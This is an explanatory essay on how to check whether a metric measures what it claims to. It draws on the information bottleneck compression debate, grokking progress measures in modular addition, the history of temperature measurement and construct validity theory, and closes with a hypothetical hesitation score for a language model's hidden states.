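Mutual information measures how much one variable tells us about another. For an input $X$ and the representation $T$ that a hidden layer computes from it,

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T\mid X), \qquad H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of $T$, our uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(T\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the input $X$. A variable with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions can identify its value.

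According to information bottleneck theory, a good representation $T$ keeps the information in the input $X$ about the label $Y$ and discards the rest. A photograph of a dog, for instance, contains detail about the grass that doesn't help to name the animal. Formally, the best representation minimizes $I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y)$, where $\beta$ sets the weight on information about the label.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked both terms during training. Their networks had up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, and learned to label each of 4,096 patterns of 12 bits yes or no. Each hidden neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. To compute the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into.

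Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases of training. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. Then, for most of the training, $I(X;T)$ fell. They called this fall compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. They believed compression largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting, or learning the training examples without being able to handle new ones.

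### Why the number fell

A network without internal noise always maps the same input $X$ to the same representation $T$, so $H(T\mid X) = 0$ and the mutual information equals $H(T)$. If every input also has its own representation, $H(T)$ equals the entropy of the inputs. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, that is 12 bits, however the network arranges their representations.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this holds for tanh networks with almost any weights. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is infinite. In either case, training could not have lowered the mutual information, so only the binned estimate fell.

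An example with four equally likely inputs and one hidden neuron shows how this happens.

| Hidden values | Bin width | Occupied bins | Binned information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 0.05, 0.1, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.05, 0.1, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.04 | 4 | 2 bits |

The true mutual information is 2 bits in every row, because the four values are always different. If training moved the neuron from the first row to the second, the binned information would drop by half, although the neuron's output would still identify the input exactly. Narrower bins recover the missing bit. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same effect in the original network, where the curves approached a constant 12 bits as the bins shrank.

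Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose mutual information partly because it doesn't change under invertible transformations, so it doesn't depend on how individual neurons encode the input. Binning also removes this property. The change from the first row to the second is invertible, yet it halves the binned number.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced the fall to the tanh function. Their simplest model has one hidden neuron that computes $\tanh(wX)$ for a normally distributed input. As the weight $w$ grows during training, more outputs pile up near −1 and 1, where tanh is almost flat. With 30 bins and an input of variance 1, the binned information is about 4.9 bits at $w = 1$, 2.0 bits at $w = 10$ and 1.2 bits at $w = 100$. The information approaches 1 bit because nearly every output falls in one of the two end bins.

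Saxe and colleagues then replaced tanh in the hidden layers with ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The compression phase disappeared from those layers, but the network still generalized well. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks that classified handwritten digits, where they estimated the information in a different way.

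Their other experiments showed that compression and generalization can occur without each other. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted. Linear networks did not compress, whether they generalized well or badly. Tanh networks also compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, so randomness in training did not cause the compression.

One part of the theory did better. When 70 of a linear network's 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task, the network's information about those inputs rose at first and then fell. But it fell while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase. The total information about the input showed no compression, so someone who tracked only the total would have missed the drop.

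### What the bins measured

The binned number did follow a real change in the network. To find out what that change was, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. The noise barely affected performance, and a digit classifier made about 50 errors on the test images with or without it.

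In a noisy version of the original network, the mutual information rose as the representations spread out and fell as those of the same class clustered. The binned entropy rose and fell at about the same times, but with different values. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had been measuring clustering. Anyone who repeats the original procedure gets the same curves, so the compression phase was a misinterpretation rather than a chance result.

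Clustering was not clearly linked to generalization either. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, compression almost vanished, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. The constrained network's test loss did not rise, while the other network's began to rise at around epoch 3,200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). One pair of networks can't settle how clustering relates to generalization, but it shows that compression isn't necessary for generalization.

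Binned entropy can fail even as a measure of clustering. In a larger digit classifier, the distances between representations showed the clusters clearly, but binned entropy stayed near its maximum throughout training, even with only two bins per neuron. Layers of that size have so many possible combinations of bins that nearly every image gets its own.

### Replies from better estimates

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered the criticism while Saxe and colleagues' paper was still under public review. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen's *Information Bottleneck* (2021), the two said that the critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and they presented a ReLU network that showed both phases.

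Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how the choice of bins could distort the estimate. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, and the largest one can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If equal-width bins cover the largest value that ever occurs, all of a layer's outputs may land in the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues therefore reset the bins for every layer and epoch so that each bin held the same number of distinct values.

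With these adaptive bins, ReLU networks compressed when trained from some random initial weights but not from others, and the average over 50 networks showed no clear trend. Networks with several other activation functions that do not flatten out at both ends did compress on average. Accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

These results show that compression, as measured by binning, doesn't require tanh. The mutual information itself is still constant or infinite in these networks, so the results don't show that it fell. In the four-input example, four adaptive bins give 2 bits for both sets of hidden values, and two adaptive bins give 1 bit for both. There is therefore no compression under adaptive binning, while bins of width 0.25 give a loss of half the information. Both rules are reasonable, and information bottleneck theory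 doesn't specify which one to use.

Lorenzen and colleagues changed the network instead of the estimate. They limited each neuron's output to 256 possible values, during both training and measurement. If two inputs produced the same rounded representation, later layers could not distinguish them. They could therefore compute the mutual information exactly over all 4,096 patterns.

In these networks, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network. Some compression is real when a network has limited precision, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it depends on the activation function. The method is of little use for more accurate networks. Mutual information values were informative for a digit classifier that passed every image through a layer of two neurons, but that classifier reached only about 90% accuracy.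 Wider classifiers exceeded 95%, but their mutual information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last.

### Binary networks in 2026

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) went further and used hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. The mutual information is then finite, but researchers usually have to estimate it from a sample. A layer of $d$ binary neurons has $2^d$ possible states. Once nearly every input in a sample of $N$ has its own state, the estimate stays at $\log_2 N$ whatever the true value is. They calculate that 10,000 images are enough for a layer of about ten neurons.

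Nothnagel and Geiger therefore doubt the earlier results from quantized networks. Eight neurons with 256 values each have about $10^{19}$ possible states, which would require $10^{35}$ samples by their rule. This is a fair objection to the results on digit images, because the images used are a small sample of all possible images. It doesn't apply to the 4,096 patterns, because those are all the possible inputs, and Lorenzen and colleagues could count the states instead of estimating them.

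Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets, mostly using layers small enough to estimate reliably how much information they held about the input. In a large majority of their experiments, this information ended at least 25% below its peak. They then correlated the information remaining at the end of training with accuracy, across networks with different initial weights and strengths of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). If compression helps, this correlation should be negative.

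The correlation ranged from −0.76 to +0.86 across 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. It was significantly positive in 12, meaning that the more compressed networks were less accurate, and significantly negative in only four. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a representation can lose information either by dropping irrelevant detail or by ceasing to be informative about the task. Mutual information with the input falls in both cases, so even an accurate measurement of compression doesn't indicate whether a network generalizes.

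The binary networks also cast doubt on part of the first phase. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, information about the input was highest at the first epoch, whereas binned estimates in ordinary networks usually rise at first. They attribute the difference to the small initial weights of ordinary networks, which put nearly all outputs into a few central bins. Some of the early rise would then come from outputs spreading into more bins.

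*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory in response to the objections about compression. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) repeats the warning that finite values of this kind generally need an extra choice, such as a bin width or an amount of noise.

### A metric built from a known mechanism

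The second case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but handles new ones only after much more training. Test accuracy can stay low for thousands of epochs and then jump. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks for metrics that show what is happening before the jump.

They trained a small one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

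Before defining any metric, Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found that it adds by rotating points around circles:

1. It represents each number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does the same for $b$.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. For the cosine it uses the school formula $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, and for the sine it uses the matching one.
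3. It scores each candidate answer $c$ by adding up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

The main network used five key frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At $k = 14$, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. At $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the correct answer scores 5.

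A sum of waves at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. That alone would not prove that the network relies on them, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the output and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

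### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these two experiments into metrics they could compute at any point in training. For both metrics, they first used a Fourier transform to split the network's output scores into waves of different frequencies.

Restricted loss is the loss computed after removing everything except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It is low if the rotation mechanism can solve the task without the rest of the network.

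Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the five key frequencies. It is high if the network needs the mechanism even for examples that it could have memorized. The reasoning is that memorized answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should raise the loss only slightly.

| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
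| 0 to 1,400 (memorization) | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the test loss did not improve while the other two metrics were changing. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly depended on the rotation mechanism for the training pairs, and the fall in restricted loss shows that the mechanism was getting better at the task. According to Nanda and colleagues, the mechanism formed well before test performance suddenly improved. That improvement came when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

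Neither metric could have predicted this jump, because Nanda and colleagues had to read the five frequencies from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, researchers typically analyse the completed mechanism and then apply the measure to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no general way to tell when a jump will come.

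*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that one frequency comes to dominate each neuron of a two-layer network, and that the frequencies' initial sizes and phases determine which one. If so, a researcher could in principle predict the key frequencies of such a simple network from its initial weights and use them to track the restricted loss during training.

### Is the weight norm good enough?

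The weight norm, the sum of squared weights, is a much simpler candidate. It also fell smoothly during circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup. Anyone can compute it during training without knowing about circles or frequencies, which makes it attractive as an early warning.

A fall in the norm has many possible causes. Once the training loss is near zero, weight decay tends to shrink the weights of any network. A smaller norm is therefore consistent with the network either building a general mechanism or storing the same memorized answers more efficiently. Excluded loss distinguishes between these because it rises only if the network comes to rely on the key frequencies.

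The norm can also stay nearly constant while something important changes. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) compares modular addition with two other tasks, including parity matching, in which a network decides whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). In modular addition, the norm fell before test performance improved. In parity matching, it stayed within about 4% of its initial plateau value and began a sustained fall only when the test loss started to improve. Lin and Wang explain that weight decay kept shrinking the weights throughout the plateau, but the updates that reduce the training loss enlarged them by about the same amount.

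Restricted loss didn't transfer well to this task either. The version that Lin and Wang adapted to parity matching plateaued for at least 5,000 epochs and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. A metric derived from one mechanism doesn't necessarily measure progress in general.

Lin and Wang propose a different indicator. They change the weight decay for 500 epochs, restore it, let training continue, and record how much sooner or later the network generalizes. Early in the plateau, the effects had no consistent order. In one example run, this changed around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still no better than guessing. From then on, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalize sooner, and larger decreases made it generalize later.

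This indicator is linked to generalization by definition, because it measures a change in when generalization occurs. But the method takes a lot of computation, with 239,260 extra training branches needed for the study's 70 networks. The indicator also gives no forecast, because the researcher has to finish each branch to obtain its value. The networks were not typical either. Of 1,000 parity-matching runs, only 105 had a long enough plateau and a sharp enough jump to qualify, and Lin and Wang analysed the first 30.

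### How far does the approach extend?

Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their metrics are specific to small networks on one task. They think larger models will need automated analysis and measures that do not depend on the task.

Research in 2026 has extended this work to other kinds of networks and training. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric mechanism in a diffusion model, which produces its answer as an image. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies the test of keeping or removing frequencies to networks trained with different learning rules. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) examines why training leads to this solution, since a network won't necessarily learn to use waves just because they can solve the task.

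All three studies, however, are about modular addition, an unusually favourable case. A researcher can test every possible input, each has one correct answer, and the Fourier transform separates the mechanism from nearly everything else. None of this is true of a language model writing an essay or answering a legal question.

A partial explanation of a large model could still lead to a useful metric, but the metric would measure only the part that the researcher had explained. Suppose a model has two mechanisms for recalling a fact and we understand only one. A metric built from that one could stay flat while the model learned the fact through the other. The score would accurately describe the known mechanism but mislead us about whether the model could recall the fact. One way to check for another mechanism is to remove the known one and see whether the ability disappears, as excluded loss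 does.

### What a theory has to supply

The two cases differ less in how good the theory was than in whether it explained the number being computed. Information bottleneck theory gave a reason to care about compression and defined it exactly, but it did not explain how a number computed from 30 bins would follow that definition in a network where the mutual information can't change. Nanda and colleagues could explain the reason for each step in their metrics, from the Fourier transform to the choice of five frequencies, and they had tested the explanation by removing the relevant parts of the output.

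A complete account of a network's mechanism isn't the only way to make this connection. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, make it with theorems about within-class variance, the average squared distance between a representation and the mean for its class. They first divide every representation by the largest norm that any input produces, so that merely scaling the network's vectors up or down doesn't affect the result. If $v$ is this variance averaged over the classes, and $Z$ is the representation after adding a small amount of Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on the same scale, then

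$$I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y) \le \frac{v}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label. If the variance falls far enough, this information has to be small. A second theorem links the same variance to errors on new examples. With two classes, each with variance $v$ and a mean on the correct side of the decision boundary at distance $m$, the error rate is at most

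$$\frac{1}{1+m^2/v}.$$

If $m^2$ is nine times $v$, the network gets no more than 10% of new examples wrong.

Both theorems give only upper limits, so a low variance gives a guarantee, but a high variance doesn't show that the network has failed. The researcher chooses the amount of noise, $\sigma$, and halving it makes the first limit four times as large. Both theorems also use the variance over all possible inputs, while researchers usually measure it on a sample. Sakamoto and Sato therefore need a third theorem to limit the difference between the variance on the training set and the variance over all inputs.

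A researcher who takes a metric from a theory can check whether the theory is detailed enough before running anything. The theory should imply that the quantity can change in the network under study, a requirement that would have ruled out mutual information for a noiseless tanh network. It should also determine the settings of the calculation or show that they don't affect the result. Bin width, for example, clearly does affect it. If there is no other measure of the property to compare with, the researcher has to rely on this reasoning even more.

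## How can a metric be checked when the property has no other measure?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model's hidden states vary more when the model wavers between answers. For a reasoning trace of $N$ tokens, the researcher takes the hidden states at one layer, $h_1, \dots, h_N$, finds their mean $\bar{h}$, and computes

$$H = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\lVert h_t-\bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

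$H$ is roughly the typical distance between a hidden state and the centre of its trace. The researcher calls it a hesitation score, but nobody can mark a trace for hesitation, because hesitation has no accepted measure. Checking $H$ would be simple if it were meant to predict correct answers, because someone can mark the answers.

Physicists once had no other measure of temperature to check thermometers against, and psychologists still have this problem with anxiety and intelligence. They have disagreed about how much a researcher must show before giving a number a name like "hesitation".

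### Testing a thermometer without a thermometer

To make a thermometer scale, one can mark the level of a liquid in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divide the tube between the marks into equal parts. The readings are true temperatures only if the liquid expands evenly, and different liquids don't expand alike. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26, so at most one of them can be right. To find out which, one would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right.

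The philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, explains why the problem is circular. We want to measure a quantity $X$ that we can't observe, so we infer it from something we can observe, $Y$. The inference needs a law, $X = f(Y)$, but testing the law requires values of both $X$ and $Y$, and we have no values of $X$. For the hesitation score, $X$ is hesitation, $Y$ is the spread of the hidden states, and the untested law is that more spread means more hesitation.

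In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to check thermometers without relying on another thermometer, by mixing water. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should end up halfway between, which is 40 on a scale where water freezes at 0 and boils at 80. In that mixture a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Deciding between them would have required measuring how much heat water takes up at each temperature, which again requires a thermometer.

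### Regnault's test of self-consistency

Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers were consistent, a weaker requirement than being correct. Whatever temperature is, an object cannot have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of the same type should agree with each other. This requirement is known as comparability. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with four kinds of glass. They were all calibrated to agree at 0 and 100 °C, but their readings diverged at higher temperatures.

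| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

At 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers could differ by 6.5 degrees because of their glass. Regnault then compared two air thermometers containing air at quite different densities and found that they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees. He concluded that only the air thermometer was trustworthy above 100 degrees.

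The test needed almost no theory of heat, so it avoided the dispute that had undermined De Luc's test. Regnault did use mercury thermometers inside the apparatus, to correct for a little air in the connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the correction was small and the test compared the final readings, however Regnault had obtained them.

But Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. Two types of thermometer could each be consistent and still disagree with each other, or every type could be inconsistent. A thermometer that Regnault filled with a different gas read about 318 when the air thermometer read 321, so even gases are not interchangeable.

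### Improving the concept and the instrument together

Chang's wider answer to the circle is epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and may then correct it. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust thermoscopes, which rank temperatures without giving numbers, because their readings mostly agreed with touch. People then used thermoscopes to find errors of touch, such as the same lukewarm water feeling warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Thermometers with numbered scales refined the concept again. The NYU notes distinguish enrichment, which adds precision or range to what people already accept, from self-correction, which changes it.

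A problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced shows how a measurement's results can be used to correct it. He wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the mixing vessel also absorbs or gives off heat. To avoid this, the vessel would have to start at the mixture's temperature, which is the unknown. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, then setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment.

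For example, suppose the liquids start at 0 and 100 degrees and would settle at 60 without the vessel. If the vessel starts at 50 and supplies a tenth of the total heat capacity, the first result is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59. Starting the vessel at 59 gives 59.9, and the next round gives 59.99. The error shrinks tenfold each time, even though nobody knew the answer in advance. But if the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, the readings converge just as fast on 62, so convergence alone is not evidence that a procedure has found the correct value.

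Chang accepts this and judges progress by qualities such as consistency, scope and explanatory power, since nobody can compare a theory directly with the truth. He describes the foundations of science as provisional in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. Bas van Fraassen similarly holds that scientists can answer "what is this quantity?" and "what counts as measuring it?" only together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*.

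The temperature case was persuasive because thermometer readings fit with other facts. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that samples of one material melt at nearly the same thermometer reading, and that gas pressure rises almost linearly with the reading. Later, the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. None of this depended on how hot anything felt, so scientists had good reason to trust thermometers over touch when the two disagreed.

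Cronbach and Meehl see the same pattern in intelligence testing. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists looked for what had misled the teachers. Trusting an instrument this much can be justified, but a researcher could also do so too early. A researcher who dismisses every disagreement as an error in the other measure makes the metric impossible to refute.

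### Letting the metric define the property

The physicist Percy Bridgman avoided the circularity by denying that there is anything beyond the measurement to get right. He had produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, and he had to invent new ones without an independent way to tell what pressure they should show. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he set out the view that philosophers call operationalism, writing that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

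One consequence is that different procedures measure different things. Surveyors measure the length of a field with a ruler, while astronomers measure the distance to the moon from the travel time of light, and for Bridgman these are strictly two concepts. Scientists may use one name for both if the results agree wherever both methods apply, but he regarded this as a convenience, not as proof that the concepts are the same.

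Operationalism encourages modest names for metrics. Mean step and second differences can give different answers about which series is smoother. To an operationalist, they measure two properties that share a name, and a paper that states its formula misleads nobody. On this view, there is also no law $X = f(Y)$ to test, because the property $X$ and the metric $Y$ are the same thing.

The drawback is that no metric can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits Donald Gillies with the point that if a method defines a concept, the method is automatically valid. The mercury thermometers would all have been correct, each measuring its own kind of temperature. Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end and that science could not connect them in simple general laws. Searching over 288 variants of a metric would likewise mean studying 288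 properties, and evidence about one would not be evidence about any other.

People who use operational definitions also tend to mean more than they have defined. Psychologists have measured hunger in rats by the time since feeding. But as Cronbach and Meehl note, anyone who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food won't accept the two as equivalent, because a rat that has been running needs more food. Bridgman later admitted that his 1927 statement, read out of context, went too far. Uljana Feest describes a weaker version that psychologists adopted, in which an operational definition is a provisional way to pick out something they don't yet understand, and so could turn out to be wrong.

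### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl call a postulated property, such as anxiety, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure, and it matters whenever no single outside standard defines the property. The evidence comes from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe.

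In their invented example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although a test of ambition should correlate with both. No single correlation settles which trait the test measures, but anxiety explains the whole pattern better than ambition does.

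A perfect correlation can be evidence against a metric. Church members should score higher than others on a test of attitudes to the church, but if the test separated the groups completely, it would probably be measuring membership rather than attitudes. Analyzing a metric's formula can also reveal a problem before anyone collects data. For example, researchers had measured empathy by how well one person predicts another's questionnaire answers. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the person making the predictions perceives people in general, so they couldn't be read as skill at understanding a particular person.

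When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment did not test the prediction properly. A researcher may change the theory and keep the metric, but the revised theory then needs to be tested on new data, because otherwise the researcher could adjust the theory to fit any result.

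Researchers often use the term "construct validity" without doing the work it requires. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few follow these recommendations, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anna Alexandrova accepts the method in principle but finds that researchers who measure happiness often avoid theorizing about it. Without a theory, they have no network to test.

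### When the method matters more than the property

Metrics can also correlate highly because they share a method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a combination of a property and a way of measuring it, and recommend measuring at least two properties by at least two methods. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates highly with measures of the same property that use different methods, and discriminant validity if it correlates weakly with measures of other properties.

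Suppose the researcher adds an "effort" score, the mean distance between neighbouring hidden states, and asks human readers to rate the same traces for hesitation and effort. The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each score's correlation with a repeat of the same measurement.

| | Hesitation, hidden states | Effort, hidden states | Hesitation, readers | Effort, readers |
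|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation, hidden states | (0.8) | | | |
| Effort, hidden states | 0.7 | (0.8) | | |
| Hesitation, readers | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.8) | |
| Effort, readers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | (0.8) |

These numbers follow if 20% of the variance in each score comes from the property, 60% from the method and 20% from noise. Two scores then correlate by 0.6 for sharing a method, plus 0.2 for sharing a property. If they measure different properties, they get only 0.1 instead of 0.2, because the two properties correlate at 0.5. The hesitation and effort scores computed from hidden states therefore correlate at 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, while the two hesitation scores, which use different methods, correlate at only 0.2.

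With 200 traces, a correlation of 0.2 would have a p-value of about 0.005, so the two hesitation scores agree more than chance would explain. They also pass Campbell and Fiske's second test, because 0.2 is higher than the 0.1 between scores that share neither property nor method. They fail the third test, which requires two measures of one property to agree more than measures of different properties by the same method, because the two hidden-state scores correlate at 0.7. A researcher who computed only those two scores might report that hesitant models work harder. The fourth test compares the pattern of correlations among properties across methods, and needs at least three properties to be informative.

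The same factor may also affect both methods. If long traces raise the hidden-state scores and also make readers see more hesitation and effort, all the correlations between methods go up. If this adds 0.3 to each, the correlation between the two hesitation scores rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but the correlation between hesitation in one method and effort in the other also rises, from 0.1 to 0.4. The difference attributable to hesitation itself is still 0.1.

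Real data can be as bad as the invented table. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The ratings correlated with word-association tests of the same traits at only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. The low correlation for courtesy was partly due to the word-association test's reliability of just 0.28. But since the ratings had a reliability of 0.82, the correlation could still have been as high as about 0.48.

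In another of their cases, only discriminant validity failed. Three subtests of social intelligence correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness in the same format. The data therefore did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability. Researchers still use the approach, and Marsh and colleagues recently extended it.

### Does the property have to cause the score?

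*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. It concludes that researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score, rather than patterns of correlation.

The difference matters when two things always occur together. Suppose hard questions make a model hesitate and, separately, make it write more, so hesitation and token count rise together. Token count then correlates with everything hesitation correlates with. On the causal account, it still doesn't measure hesitation, because changing how much the model hesitates on the same question wouldn't change the count. If hesitation itself made the model write more, token count would be a valid measure of it, even if a crude one.

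Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009) reply in *The end of construct validity* that validity is a property of the test: its sensitivity to the attribute it is meant to measure. They say most working researchers already use the word this way.

The causal definition does not include a way to find out whether it holds. Hathcoat separates whether scores reflect a real attribute from how a researcher could justify saying that they do. Justifying it requires predictions and experiments much like those that Cronbach and Meehl recommend. Their recommendations already include deliberately changing the attribute and checking whether the score changes, so in practice the two approaches overlap more than their definitions suggest.

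Stone, who defends construct validity, separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. We can then ask whether a score tracks a given definition of hesitation without first deciding whether hesitation is a good concept for describing language models. Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity requires the attribute to exist, so for them a score for a property that doesn't exist cannot be valid.

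It is hard to establish that a measured property exists, even in physics. Paul Teller argues that phrases such as "the velocity of sound in air" rest on so many idealizations that no exact value in the world corresponds to them. The history of temperature suggests that scientists have to start measuring before they can settle this question. In De Luc's time, many scientists thought heat was a material substance. On the causal account, their thermometers were valid anyway, but they had no way to know it.

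The definition also doesn't specify how much of the variation in a metric the property must cause. If hesitation caused 2% of the variation in $H$ and vocabulary caused the rest, hesitation would still be one of the causes. Cronbach and Meehl ask how much of the score comes from the property, which is usually the more useful question for a metric.

Still, the causal account helps researchers catch a mistake that is easy to make with neural networks. Many properties of text vary together, so a metric can have all the expected correlations on ordinary text but fail when someone changes one property alone.

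### What would earn the name "hesitation"?

Regnault's test is the easiest to apply. The researcher varies something that should not affect hesitation, for example by moving to the next layer or rewording each trace without changing its argument, and checks whether $H$ still ranks the traces in the same order. Rerunning the program on an unchanged trace is no use, because it returns the same number. If the ranking differs each time, $H$ isn't a consistent measure of anything general. A stable ranking is little evidence that $H$ measures hesitation, because token count would be just as stable from layer to layer.

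An operationalist could publish $H$ today, preferably under the name "spread around the trace mean at layer 20". The name "hesitation" would be harmless as an abbreviation, but a high score would then not support the conclusion that the model was unsure of its answer, which most readers would draw anyway.

To claim construct validity, the researcher has to define hesitation and say what follows from the definition. If hesitation means wavering between answers, $H$ should be higher for questions with two defensible answers than for equally long questions with one. It should rise before the model changes its answer. It should also be higher at points where restarting the model several times leads to different answers. Each prediction could fail, and they concern different kinds of behaviour, so if all three hold, the evidence is stronger than it would be from three versions of the same test.

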